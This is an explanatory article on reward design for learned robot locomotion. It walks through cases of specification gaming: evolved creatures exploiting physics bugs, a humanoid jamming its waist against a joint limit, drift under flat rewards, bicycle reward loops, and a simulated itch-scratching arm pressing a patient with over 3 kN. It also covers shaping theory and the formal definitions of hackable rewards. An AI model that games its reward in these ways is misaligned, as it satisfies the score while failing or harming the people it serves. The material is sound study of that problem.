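Researchers ran into the same problem long before deep learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from people who evolve simulated creatures. The computer randomly varies a population of creatures, scores each one and breeds from the best. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly for a moment. Some added a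 somersault to keep going. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Another researcher, Peter Krcah, wanted creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and evolution sometimes produced a tall tower that never moved. So he switched to scoring the height reached by the block that started lowest. A motionless tower scored nothing under this rule, but some tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before. These had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first, and swung the foot high into the air as it fell.

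A robot with a fixed body can't grow taller during training. Lehman and colleagues also chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. Krcah's second attempt is still instructive, because he closed one loophole by changing what he measured, and the new measure had another.

An experiment by Heess and colleagues suggests how to tell whether ANYmal's dragging leg came from the reward or from a search that got stuck. Their simulated humanoid learned very different gaits in runs with identical settings. Some odd gaits came with slower learning or a lower final score, which suggests that those runs had got stuck. Others scored as well as the rest, so the reward did not penalise them relative to the other gaits. If the ANYmal policies that drag a leg score lower than those that trot cleanly, another training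 run may be enough, but if they score the same, the reward needs to change.

### A joint without a term

Bora's humanoid has a waist joint that lets the upper body twist. For training on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on twisting, because the settings came from a robot that turns with its hips. The robot then walked with its torso twisted to one side, at the waist's 45-degree limit, for every step of the test.

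Even if no reward term depends directly on a joint, its position still affects everything else a little. Suppose that twisting the waist makes balancing slightly easier, which adds 0.1 points of reward per radian. Nothing offsets that gain, so more twist is always better until the joint reaches its stop. Bora's argument needs only that the benefit keeps rising across the joint's range, even if it is tiny.

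The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a rest position $q_0$:

$$-\mu\,(q - q_0)^2$$

With $\mu = 1$, the same benefit of 0.1 points per radian moves the waist by only 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), because beyond that the penalty grows faster than the benefit. In his final version, Bora instead included a target waist angle in the command and rewarded the robot for reaching it. The target was zero half the time, which also taught the robot to keep its torso straight.

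Anyone choosing between the two policies from the training logs would have picked the twisted one. It earned an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of episodes, while the corrected policy earned 25.7 and fell in 5.3%. The rewards aren't really comparable, since the two policies trained on different formulas, but the fall rates are a better comparison. The twisted policy may have fallen less often because a waist jammed against its stop can't sway, though Bora didn't test that explanation.

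*Beyond Reward Hacking* is a single-author preprint about one simulated robot, and its results come from a single training seed. The size of the effect depends on the training run, and another run might have left the waist in a different position. The argument about unpenalised joints doesn't depend on the run.

*DeepWalk* (2021), which trained a two-legged robot to walk in any direction, had a similar problem with the ankle. The reward included a term for foot clearance, the height of the swinging foot above the ground. The robot learned to walk on the outer edges of its feet, presumably because tilting a foot raises part of it without lifting the leg. The researchers stopped this by including the foot's roll angle in the clearance term. The original clearance term had rewarded the ankle's tilt, whereas the waist drifted to its limit through some side effect.

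### A term too flat near its target

Bora's robot also crept forward whenever the command was to stand still. The reward for following commands was the bell-shaped curve familiar from ANYmal, which for a commanded speed of zero becomes

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{v^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 0.5$$

where $v$ is the speed of the drift. At 0.2 metres per second the robot still earns 0.85 of the available point. It would cover 12 metres in a minute.

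Losing 15% of the reward may look like enough to discourage this, but training also compares standing still with drifting very slowly. For small speeds, the curve is close to

$$1 - \frac{v^2}{\sigma^2}$$

and the loss shrinks with the square of the speed. At 0.05 metres per second it is only 0.01. Meanwhile, drifting may bring some small benefit. Bora's example is that stepping slightly forward could be easier to balance than standing still. If the benefit is $b$ points for every metre per second, it shrinks only in proportion to the speed, so at low enough speeds it always exceeds the loss. The total is

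$$1 - \frac{v^2}{\sigma^2} + b\,v$$

and its slope at $v = 0$ is $b$. Whenever $b$ is positive, the robot can improve its score by starting to move, and the best speed is about $b\sigma^2/2$.

To fix this, Bora subtracts a penalty proportional to the speed, $\lambda v$. The slope at zero speed becomes $b - \lambda$, which is negative whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $b$, so even the slightest drift lowers the score. The table shows both versions for an invented benefit of 0.4 points for every metre per second, using Bora's weight of 1.5 for the linear penalty. All figures are changes in score compared with standing still.

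| Drift (m/s) | Tracking loss | Benefit | Total without linear cost | Total with linear cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.010 | +0.020 | +0.010 | −0.065 |
| 0.10 | −0.039 | +0.040 | +0.001 | −0.149 |
| 0.20 | −0.148 | +0.080 | −0.068 | −0.368 |

Without the linear cost, the robot does best by drifting at 0.05 metres per second. With it, standing still is best.

A narrower bell curve would reduce the drift but never eliminate it, because the curve is still flat at the top. Halving $\sigma^2$ only halves the drift. A narrower curve would also give an untrained robot even less guidance when its speed is far from the target. The linear penalty has no flat spot at zero, and Bora applied it only when the command was to stand still, so it doesn't interfere with walking.

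After this change, the robot drifted at 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. Bora doesn't give the speed before the change, so the size of the improvement is unclear. His proof also shows only that a small drift doesn't increase the reward. It doesn't rule out a quite different movement that scores higher.

The same flat top may affect Bora's repair of the waist. The reward for reaching the target angle is also a bell curve, so any steady pull on the waist should hold it slightly off target. Waist errors in his training logs averaged 0.057 to 0.067 radians (3 to 4 degrees), which is consistent with this effect, although ordinary control imprecision would look the same.

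### A flaw in the simulator

A reward can measure the right thing and still produce nonsensical behaviour if the simulation is inaccurate. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, the simulator used smaller time steps for robots with many cells, on the assumption that they were less stable, and larger steps for robots with few cells.

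Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the simulator's time step large. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up with a strong force. Each push added energy that had no physical source, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and slide quickly across the floor.

The robots really did travel across the simulated ground, so measuring distance more carefully would not have helped. The researchers had to fix the simulator's physics instead. They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

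Sims had encountered two flaws of this kind. His swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast, because the simulator's errors built up during fast motion and propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some of his jumping creatures knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After he fixed these flaws, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

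A gait that depends on such a flaw can't work on a physical robot, because real ground doesn't create energy, but the twisted waist and the backward hop could both work on hardware.

### When is an odd gait good enough?

One could reply that a robot has no reason to move like a person or an animal, and that any gait that meets the specification is valid, however strange it looks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses "naturalness" to mean that the robot did the task in the way the rater expected, and a rater's expectations can be wrong.

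Lehman and colleagues report cases that support this view. In one, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touches the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The robot could use its feet while turning over because the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second.

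In another case, the odd solution was better than the expected one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors, which had to drive toward a light. The textbook solution steers gently left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun toward the light in loops. Spinning looked inefficient, but it still worked at high speed, coped better with differences between individual robots and left them stuck in corners less often. Penalising it because it looked wrong would have produced worse robots.

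This defence doesn't cover the HumanoidBench policies very well. The raters scored task success separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 67 policies averaged 0.10, compared with 0.33 under the HumanoidBench rewards on the same scale. So the raters objected to more than style. Clear success in a very unnatural manner was less common. Across all four sets of tasks in the study, raters considered the task largely or fully done in 75 clips, and found 11 of those very unnatural.

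The defence works only as far as the specification covers what the designer cares about. An odd gait is harmless if it does the job, stays within the hardware's limits and keeps working when conditions change a little. A simulated character in a film can walk on its elbows without hurting anyone, but on a physical robot a similarly odd gait can be the first sign of a problem that the reward left out.

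A reward can also leave out wear on the robot. The walking reward in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024), a paper about a robot built for research on learned control, limits contact forces to protect the gearboxes. It also penalises joints for moving far from their normal positions, to prevent "aggressive and dangerous motions". A robot that stamps its feet or thrashes its arms may follow its commands perfectly and still wear itself out. The twisted waist is less obvious, because a motor that keeps pushing a joint against its stop may overheat while the robot appears to walk steadily.

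Some arm movement is useful because it helps the robot balance. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) therefore sets separate limits for the upper and lower body. The researchers first measured how the joints moved under an ordinary policy. They then let the legs keep most of their range so that the robot could still react quickly, but restricted the arms more tightly. They reasoned that walking and carrying loads need little arm movement, and that any more mostly comes from the policy oscillating. A designer who sees an odd movement can similarly check whether the robot gets worse at its task without it.

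A robot may fall if its gait suits only the exact conditions of training. Heess and colleagues suspected that training on a single kind of ground produces such peculiar gaits. They trained a simulated two-legged walker and a four-legged robot on flat ground and on hurdles, then changed the friction, added rubble, altered the strength of the motors and tilted the ground. The policies trained on hurdles tended to cope better, though the comparison used only representative policies from each group. Watson and Ficici's spinning robots did well by this standard, because they worked in more conditions than the textbook solution.

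A strange movement near people can be dangerous even if the robot never falls. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a simulated task in which a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored at least 75% of the reference reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but they were too weak to bring the score down. A second reward in the same benchmark, meant to represent human preferences, gave the policy a low score.

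## Can a reward function be written that cannot be exploited?

Bora found the twisted waist only after training a policy, and fixed it with a reward term for that one joint. It would be better to know before training that a reward has no such faults. Theory helps only partly, because although designers can add guidance to a reward without changing which behaviour scores best, a reward that differs at all from what they want will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

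### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They added a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward as it approached the goal and losing nothing as it rode away.

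*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. Without discounting, going straight to the goal from the position farthest from it gives a return of −3 + 100 = 97.

Now suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move between positions that brings the bicycle closer to the goal. Riding straight to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. But moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this any number of times. Each repetition adds a point to the final return, so the bicycle can always earn more by delaying the finish.

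Discounting makes the exploit less rewarding but does not always prevent it. With a discount factor of 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth about 103 points and moving back and forth forever about 51. If the bonus is 5 points instead of 3, riding to the goal is worth 109 points, but moving back and forth is worth 151.

### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't create such loops. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which works like height on a hillside. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

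$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions, and also 9 to the goal. Without discounting, a move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3.

| | Straight to the goal | One move forward, one back |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 97 | −2 |
| Bonus for moving forward | 106 | +1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 106 | −2 |

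The robot loses as many points by going around the loop as it did before the designer added anything. Every route from the far end to the goal gains exactly 9 points, however many detours it takes.

To see why this works in general, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. The same cancellation happens at every later step, so the sum reduces to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. In a long episode $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy does not affect its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

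When a robot's fall ends an episode early at step $T$, the leftover $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on when and how it fell, which could make falling attractive. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. The bicycle's goal can have a potential of 9 because there is no discounting and every finished route ends there. A time limit does no harm if the algorithm adds the critic's estimate of the future return, as in the ANYmal training. Under the shaped reward, a correct estimate is lower by $\Phi(s_T)$, which cancels the leftover.

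Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of change to the reward, except rescaling all of it, may make an inferior policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### A guarantee that also protects mistakes

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever the task reward favours, including its faults. Suppose Bora had tried to straighten the waist with the potential $\Phi = -q^2$, where $q$ is the waist angle in radians. At the 45-degree limit, the potential is −0.617. With a discount factor of 0.99, twisting to the limit in one step costs 0.611 points. But each further step spent there earns about 0.006, because

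$$0.99 \times (-0.617) + 0.617 \approx 0.006$$

The discounted sum of these small rewards is 0.611, so the robot recovers the whole penalty by staying twisted. An ordinary penalty of $q^2$ would subtract 0.617 points at every step, or about 62 in total. Correcting a wrong task reward requires changing which policy scores best, and potential-based shaping can't do that.

Potential-based shaping is meant to make learning easier. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a state is the best return obtainable from there. Under that potential, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so the robot could choose well by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows these returns before training, but a designer can guess them. In one of the original experiments, a program had to cross a grid. It lost 1 point per move, and its moves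 went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The guessed return was therefore minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates of future return and training without shaping.

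### Shaping on a running humanoid

Most early successes with potential-based shaping came from grids and other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid that learned to run at up to about 3.5 metres per second. They fixed its arms and trained the ten leg joints.

The baseline reward covered speed, turning, smoothness, torque, joint limits and falls. To this the researchers added three common posture terms, which favoured an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and straight, symmetrical legs. They trained three sets of policies, with ten runs in each set. The first set received the posture terms as ordinary rewards at every step, the second received them in potential-based form, and the third received only the baseline reward. The researchers compared all the policies by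 their baseline reward.

Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly and ended with a slightly higher baseline reward. Its runs were more consistent, with a final variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for ordinary posture rewards and 2.025 for the baseline.

Potential-based shaping was also much less sensitive to badly chosen weights. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one posture term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it. As the ordinary rewards grew, the robot met the posture targets but ran less well. A large reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running torso naturally leans and sways. The potential-based versions gave similar results across most of the range. Even at the tuned weights, ordinary rewards held the body at a height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly on target, while robots with potential-based shaping ran with the body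 at 0.639 metres.

Policies trained on the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues suspect that this posture helped the robot stay upright early in training and then persisted. Potential-based shaping removed the posture and slightly raised the baseline reward, which suggests that training had got stuck in a local optimum and that the baseline reward did not favour inward legs. An ANYmal that drags a leg could have the same problem, in which case potential-based shaping might help.

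The experiment did not quite use the method that Ng and colleagues proved safe. Training was unstable when the shaping formula included the discount factor, so Jeon and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ in that formula but kept 0.99 for the return. The sum then no longer cancels completely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

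The last term is an ordinary reward for $\Phi$ at 1% of its weight. Even with the weight multiplied by ten, this term is only a tenth of an ordinary reward at the original weight, which fits the tolerance Jeon and colleagues observed. The formula may also explain the instability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that holds a perfect posture with a potential of 1 loses 0.01 points at every step. In theory these losses balance out over time, but they are a confusing signal for a critic that is still learning.

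### When the score goes up and the behaviour gets worse

Shaping theory takes the task reward as given. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can safely maximise a proxy instead of the true reward. The true reward is a formula for what the designer wants. Nobody has this formula for walking, and tasks that depend on the past may not have one that uses only the current state and action, but assuming the formula exists makes the question precise.

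Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average returns of a policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A switch that leaves either reward unchanged doesn't count as hacking.

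Two rewards are unhackable if they rank all policies identically, in which case Skalse and colleagues call them equivalent. They are also unhackable if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, no other pairs of rewards are unhackable.

Here is a walking example with invented returns. The proxy rewards speed but has no term for a dragging leg.

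| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trot | 10 | 10 |
| Trot with a dragging leg | 6 | 10 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |
| Clean trot in 80% of episodes, standing in 20% | 8 | 8 |

If the robot could use only the first three policies, these rewards would be unhackable. The proxy scores the clean trot and the dragging one equally, but it never reverses their order. The fourth policy makes the rewards hackable because it scores higher than the dragging trot under the true reward (8 to 6) but lower under the proxy (8 to 10).

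Adjusting the proxy's score for dragging doesn't easily solve this. If the score is 8 instead of 10, a robot that trots cleanly in 70% of episodes and otherwise stands still gets a return of 7 under both rewards, which is higher than dragging's true return of 6 but lower than its proxy return of 8. Only a score of exactly 6 rules out every reversal, and then the proxy ranks all these policies just as the true reward does.

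The fourth policy makes one random choice per episode and keeps to it. Most learned policies choose again at every step, and mixing two behaviours that way can produce quite different behaviour. In Skalse and colleagues' hallway example, a robot that chooses once between left and right ends up at one end, while one that chooses again at every step wanders.

Their theorem still covers such policies, because the return has a simple structure:

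$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. If a designer can adjust the policy slightly in every way, these visit counts can shift slightly in every direction the environment allows. Each of the two rewards is like a tilted plane above a map of visit counts. Unless both planes slope in exactly the same direction, some small shift in the visit counts raises one reward and lowers the other.

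### Fewer policies to choose from

The theorem also holds if the set contains only policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best, so excluding the terrible policies that a good learning algorithm would never settle on does not rule out reversals. It holds for almost deterministic policies too, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

A finite set of policies is different because it leaves gaps between them. The first three policies in the table show how a proxy can tie two policies without reversing any pair. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy of this kind exists for any finite set, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the visit counts not all lie on a single line. Suppose three policies differ only in whether the robot walks in none, half or all of its episodes.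 Any reward must rank them in that order, in the opposite order, or all equal, so a proxy can't tie just two of them.

Even when an unhackable proxy exists, a designer may not find it. Skalse and colleagues give an example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer those two.

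Simplifying the values can cause the same problem. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom but only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both together. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any single detail that remains. This condition is hard to meet with a short walking reward, since wear, noise, posture and safety can easily matter more together than a small error in speed.

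An engineer choosing among twenty finished policies has a finite set, but training searches a continuous range of policies. However, a neural network can't adjust its action in every state independently, because it has far fewer weights than the robot has possible states. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the question for neural networks. For restricted but infinite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues give one example in which a useful unhackable proxy exists and another in which the same proxy fails.

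### From possible to likely

A hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, a reward can also count as hackable because an excellent policy gets a low proxy score, even though training is unlikely to find that policy and it would do no harm. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice.

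They also describe experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and trained policies on them. Hacking occurred in five of nine settings, but the researchers built these proxies to study hacking, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often it happens with ordinary walking rewards. It is more worrying that in some cases the true and proxy rewards rose together at first, until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who checked the behaviour only early in training would have trusted the proxy.

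A reward that seems safe with one algorithm may fail with a better one, even though the formula hasn't changed. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2021) on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers often use to compare algorithms. A better-tuned learning process discovered cartwheeling, which scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

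A recent locomotion experiment shows how much a simple reward can leave undecided. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with the reward

$$R = \frac{5\,\mathrm{clip}(v/v^*,\,0,\,1) + 1}{6}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the torso, $v^*$ is the commanded speed, and the clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The walker learned to drag its torso along the ground. A four-legged Unitree Go2, trained with a similar two-term reward, learned to vibrate its legs.

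The researchers then added data from a model predictive controller, which uses a physics model to plan movements a short way ahead. When this data made up 25% of the stored experience, the walker learned to walk upright and the Go2 learned to trot in all five runs for each robot. The reward formulas stayed the same, and the returns were similar to those of the unusable gaits.

Similar returns don't prove a reversal, but they leave little to prevent one. The method also still requires someone to specify the gait, because the researchers designed the planning controller's cost function to produce the movement they wanted. The walker failed to learn a regular gait when 50% or more of the data came from that controller.

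### What the theorems leave to the engineer

When a reward term is there only to help the robot find a gait, writing it as potential-based shaping reduces the harm from a badly chosen weight. A term that describes something the designer wants, such as a straight waist, belongs in the task reward, where it can change which policy scores best.

The size of a possible reversal matters more in practice than whether one exists. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than $\eta$ points at any step, a policy's returns under the two differ by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. When the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the smaller of the two margins can't exceed that amount. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01 points per step, the limit is 1 point. If the proxy ignores a dragging leg for which the designer would subtract half a point at every step, the limit is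 at least 50 points, which is too loose to give much assurance.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to inaccurate simulators. Under much the same conditions as for rewards, it proves that a simulator that differs from reality ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, again leaving aside trivial and equivalent cases. It also gives a limit on the simulator's error that keeps any reversal small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. To guarantee that no reversal exceeds 1 point in both the simulator and reality, the simulator may misplace only about 0.0001 of the next-state probability for any state and action.

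No simulator of a legged robot comes close to that. A simulator that predicts one exact next position puts all of the probability in the wrong place if the real robot ends up a millimetre away. The guarantee then covers a planning horizon of only two steps, or 0.04 seconds at fifty steps per second. Yet policies trained in such simulators walk on physical robots, so the worst case is a poor guide to the typical case.

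The proofs for rewards and for simulators cover only a finite number of states and actions, as does the theorem of Abel and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues want future work to weigh each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests measures based on correlation, citing work by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) on proxies that correlate with the true reward.

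For now, Skalse and colleagues see two ways to prevent hacking while still maximising a reward: limiting the available policies or limiting the optimisation. They also recommend treating training on a learned reward model as a way to produce a policy under controlled conditions, and validating that policy before deployment. The same precautions apply to a hand-written reward for walking.

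## How do designers find out whether a reward is right?

Engineers usually check a walking reward by training a policy on it and watching the result. If the robot drags a leg, they change a weight in the reward and train again. Human judgement still shapes the policy, but between training runs rather than during them. This cycle is called iterative reward design, and most people who practise it describe it as trial and error.

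*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their published rewards for self-driving cars. Researchers answered for eight publications. In every case, they had written a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it by hand until the car drove to their satisfaction.

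Knox and colleagues object that a reward should define the problem, whereas trial and error adjusts the reward to suit one learning algorithm, so it may work badly with others. They also suspect that designers tune a reward on short runs and then train for much longer on the final version. Short runs would miss any reward hacking that appears only late in training. They accept trial and error in two cases: tuning shaping terms that are kept separate from the task reward, and revising the task reward after a trained policy has revealed something about what the designer wants. Correcting ANYmal's dragging leg arguably belongs to the second case.

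### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues adapted the food-and-water grid of Singh and colleagues to study trial and error under controlled conditions. As before, the task metric is the number of steps in which the agent is not hungry, and the reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It counts as hungry whenever it did not eat in the previous step.

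They first tested whether a reward that works well in one setup also works well in another. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every state, and ranked the rewards by the total time the agents stayed fed during training. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward, the agent stayed fed for about 94,300 of a possible 400,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Because the count covers all of training, a reward also ranks low if agents learn the right behaviour from it slowly.

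Next, 30 people each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students. The ten best entries earned a bonus. Participants tried about four rewards each. All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric itself, but 97% of participants added something to it.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly from the rules of the grid and compared it with the best policy for the task metric. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to equally good behaviour, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

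The study also tested for overfitting, meaning here that a reward is tuned so closely to one algorithm or its settings that it works worse with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and chose one that scored 1,031.

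This test was strict. Booth and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms instead of each participant's own. They counted a participant as overfitting if any discarded reward did clearly better than the final one with any of the three. If rankings of rewards barely agree between algorithms, even someone who picked a final reward at random would often be counted as overfitting. The 68% therefore shows that the final rewards often transferred badly, but it is weaker evidence that tuning caused this.

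### Scoring moments instead of behaviour

The 16 invalid rewards came mainly from a mistake in reasoning. In 83% of the sessions, participants judged how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. One participant rated being fed and not thirsty as best (1.0) and being hungry and thirsty as worst (−1.0). Because they considered thirst worse than hunger, they gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty.

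Each number looks reasonable, but training maximises their sum. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the agent becomes thirsty exactly ten steps after a drink, and the food is nine steps away. It can walk to the food, eat once, walk back thirsty and drink, all in 20 steps, or it can stay at the water and keep drinking. The table leaves out discounting and, for comparison, includes the best reward that Singh and colleagues found.

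| | Stay at the water for 20 steps | Go to the food and back in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's reward | 20 × 0.3 = 6.0 | 9 × 0.3 + 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 + 0.3 = −5.0 |
| Best reward of Singh and colleagues | 20 × (−0.01) = −0.20 | −0.09 + 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.01 = −0.05 |
| Task metric | 0 | 1 |

Under the participant's reward, the agent can accumulate reward by waiting at the water. The reward of Singh and colleagues penalizes every step on which the agent is hungry, even if it isn't thirsty, so the agent gets more reward by going to eat.

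If the food were three steps away, the agent could eat seven times before it got thirsty. The 14-step round trip would then earn 5.2 points under the participant's reward, compared with 4.2 for staying put. A designer who tested only that layout would see the agent behave as intended.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. Accumulation is also a problem in HumanoidBench's crawling reward, because a robot can collect posture points at every step without going anywhere.

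### From a grid to a robot

The grid is small enough for researchers to calculate the best policy exactly, without a learning algorithm. If that policy is to drink endlessly, the participant's reward must be at fault. Nobody can do this calculation for a legged robot, so a bad gait may come from the reward, the simulator or a search that got stuck on a poor policy. Complexity doesn't explain the participants' mistakes either, since the reward had only four numbers.

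The percentages don't carry over to robotics, though. The participants had an hour with a game that was probably new to most of them. Each training run used one random layout, so some participants may never have seen the hardest one. An engineer who works on a robot for months sees far more failures and has more chances to correct them. But the grid was easier than robotics in another way, because it had an exact task metric, which natural walking lacks.

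Some evidence from other tasks suggests that the best reward weights depend on the algorithm's settings. In experiments that included a simulated moon landing, *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that the best weight for a distance term depended strongly on these settings, while the best weights for velocity depended on them less. It recommends tuning the weights and settings together. Someone who copies a walking reward from a paper may therefore need the paper's discount factor and learning rate as well as its weights.

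Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then change the training reward freely and still judge every policy by the same standard, though that standard can itself be wrong. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey that covers automated versions of the design cycle, also recommends that the measurements used to judge a policy stay stable while other things change.

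### An average that hid a failed leg lift

Bora found several misleading numbers while training the simulated humanoid whose waist had twisted while its training statistics improved. Later in training, the robot had to lift one leg while standing on the other. A reference motion specified the angle of each joint over time, and the training program made the lift larger in stages. Before each increase, a gate checked that the average joint error was below 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees.

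All seven increases passed the gate as early as its rules allowed, but the robot never learned to stand on one leg. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), while the logged average error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians.

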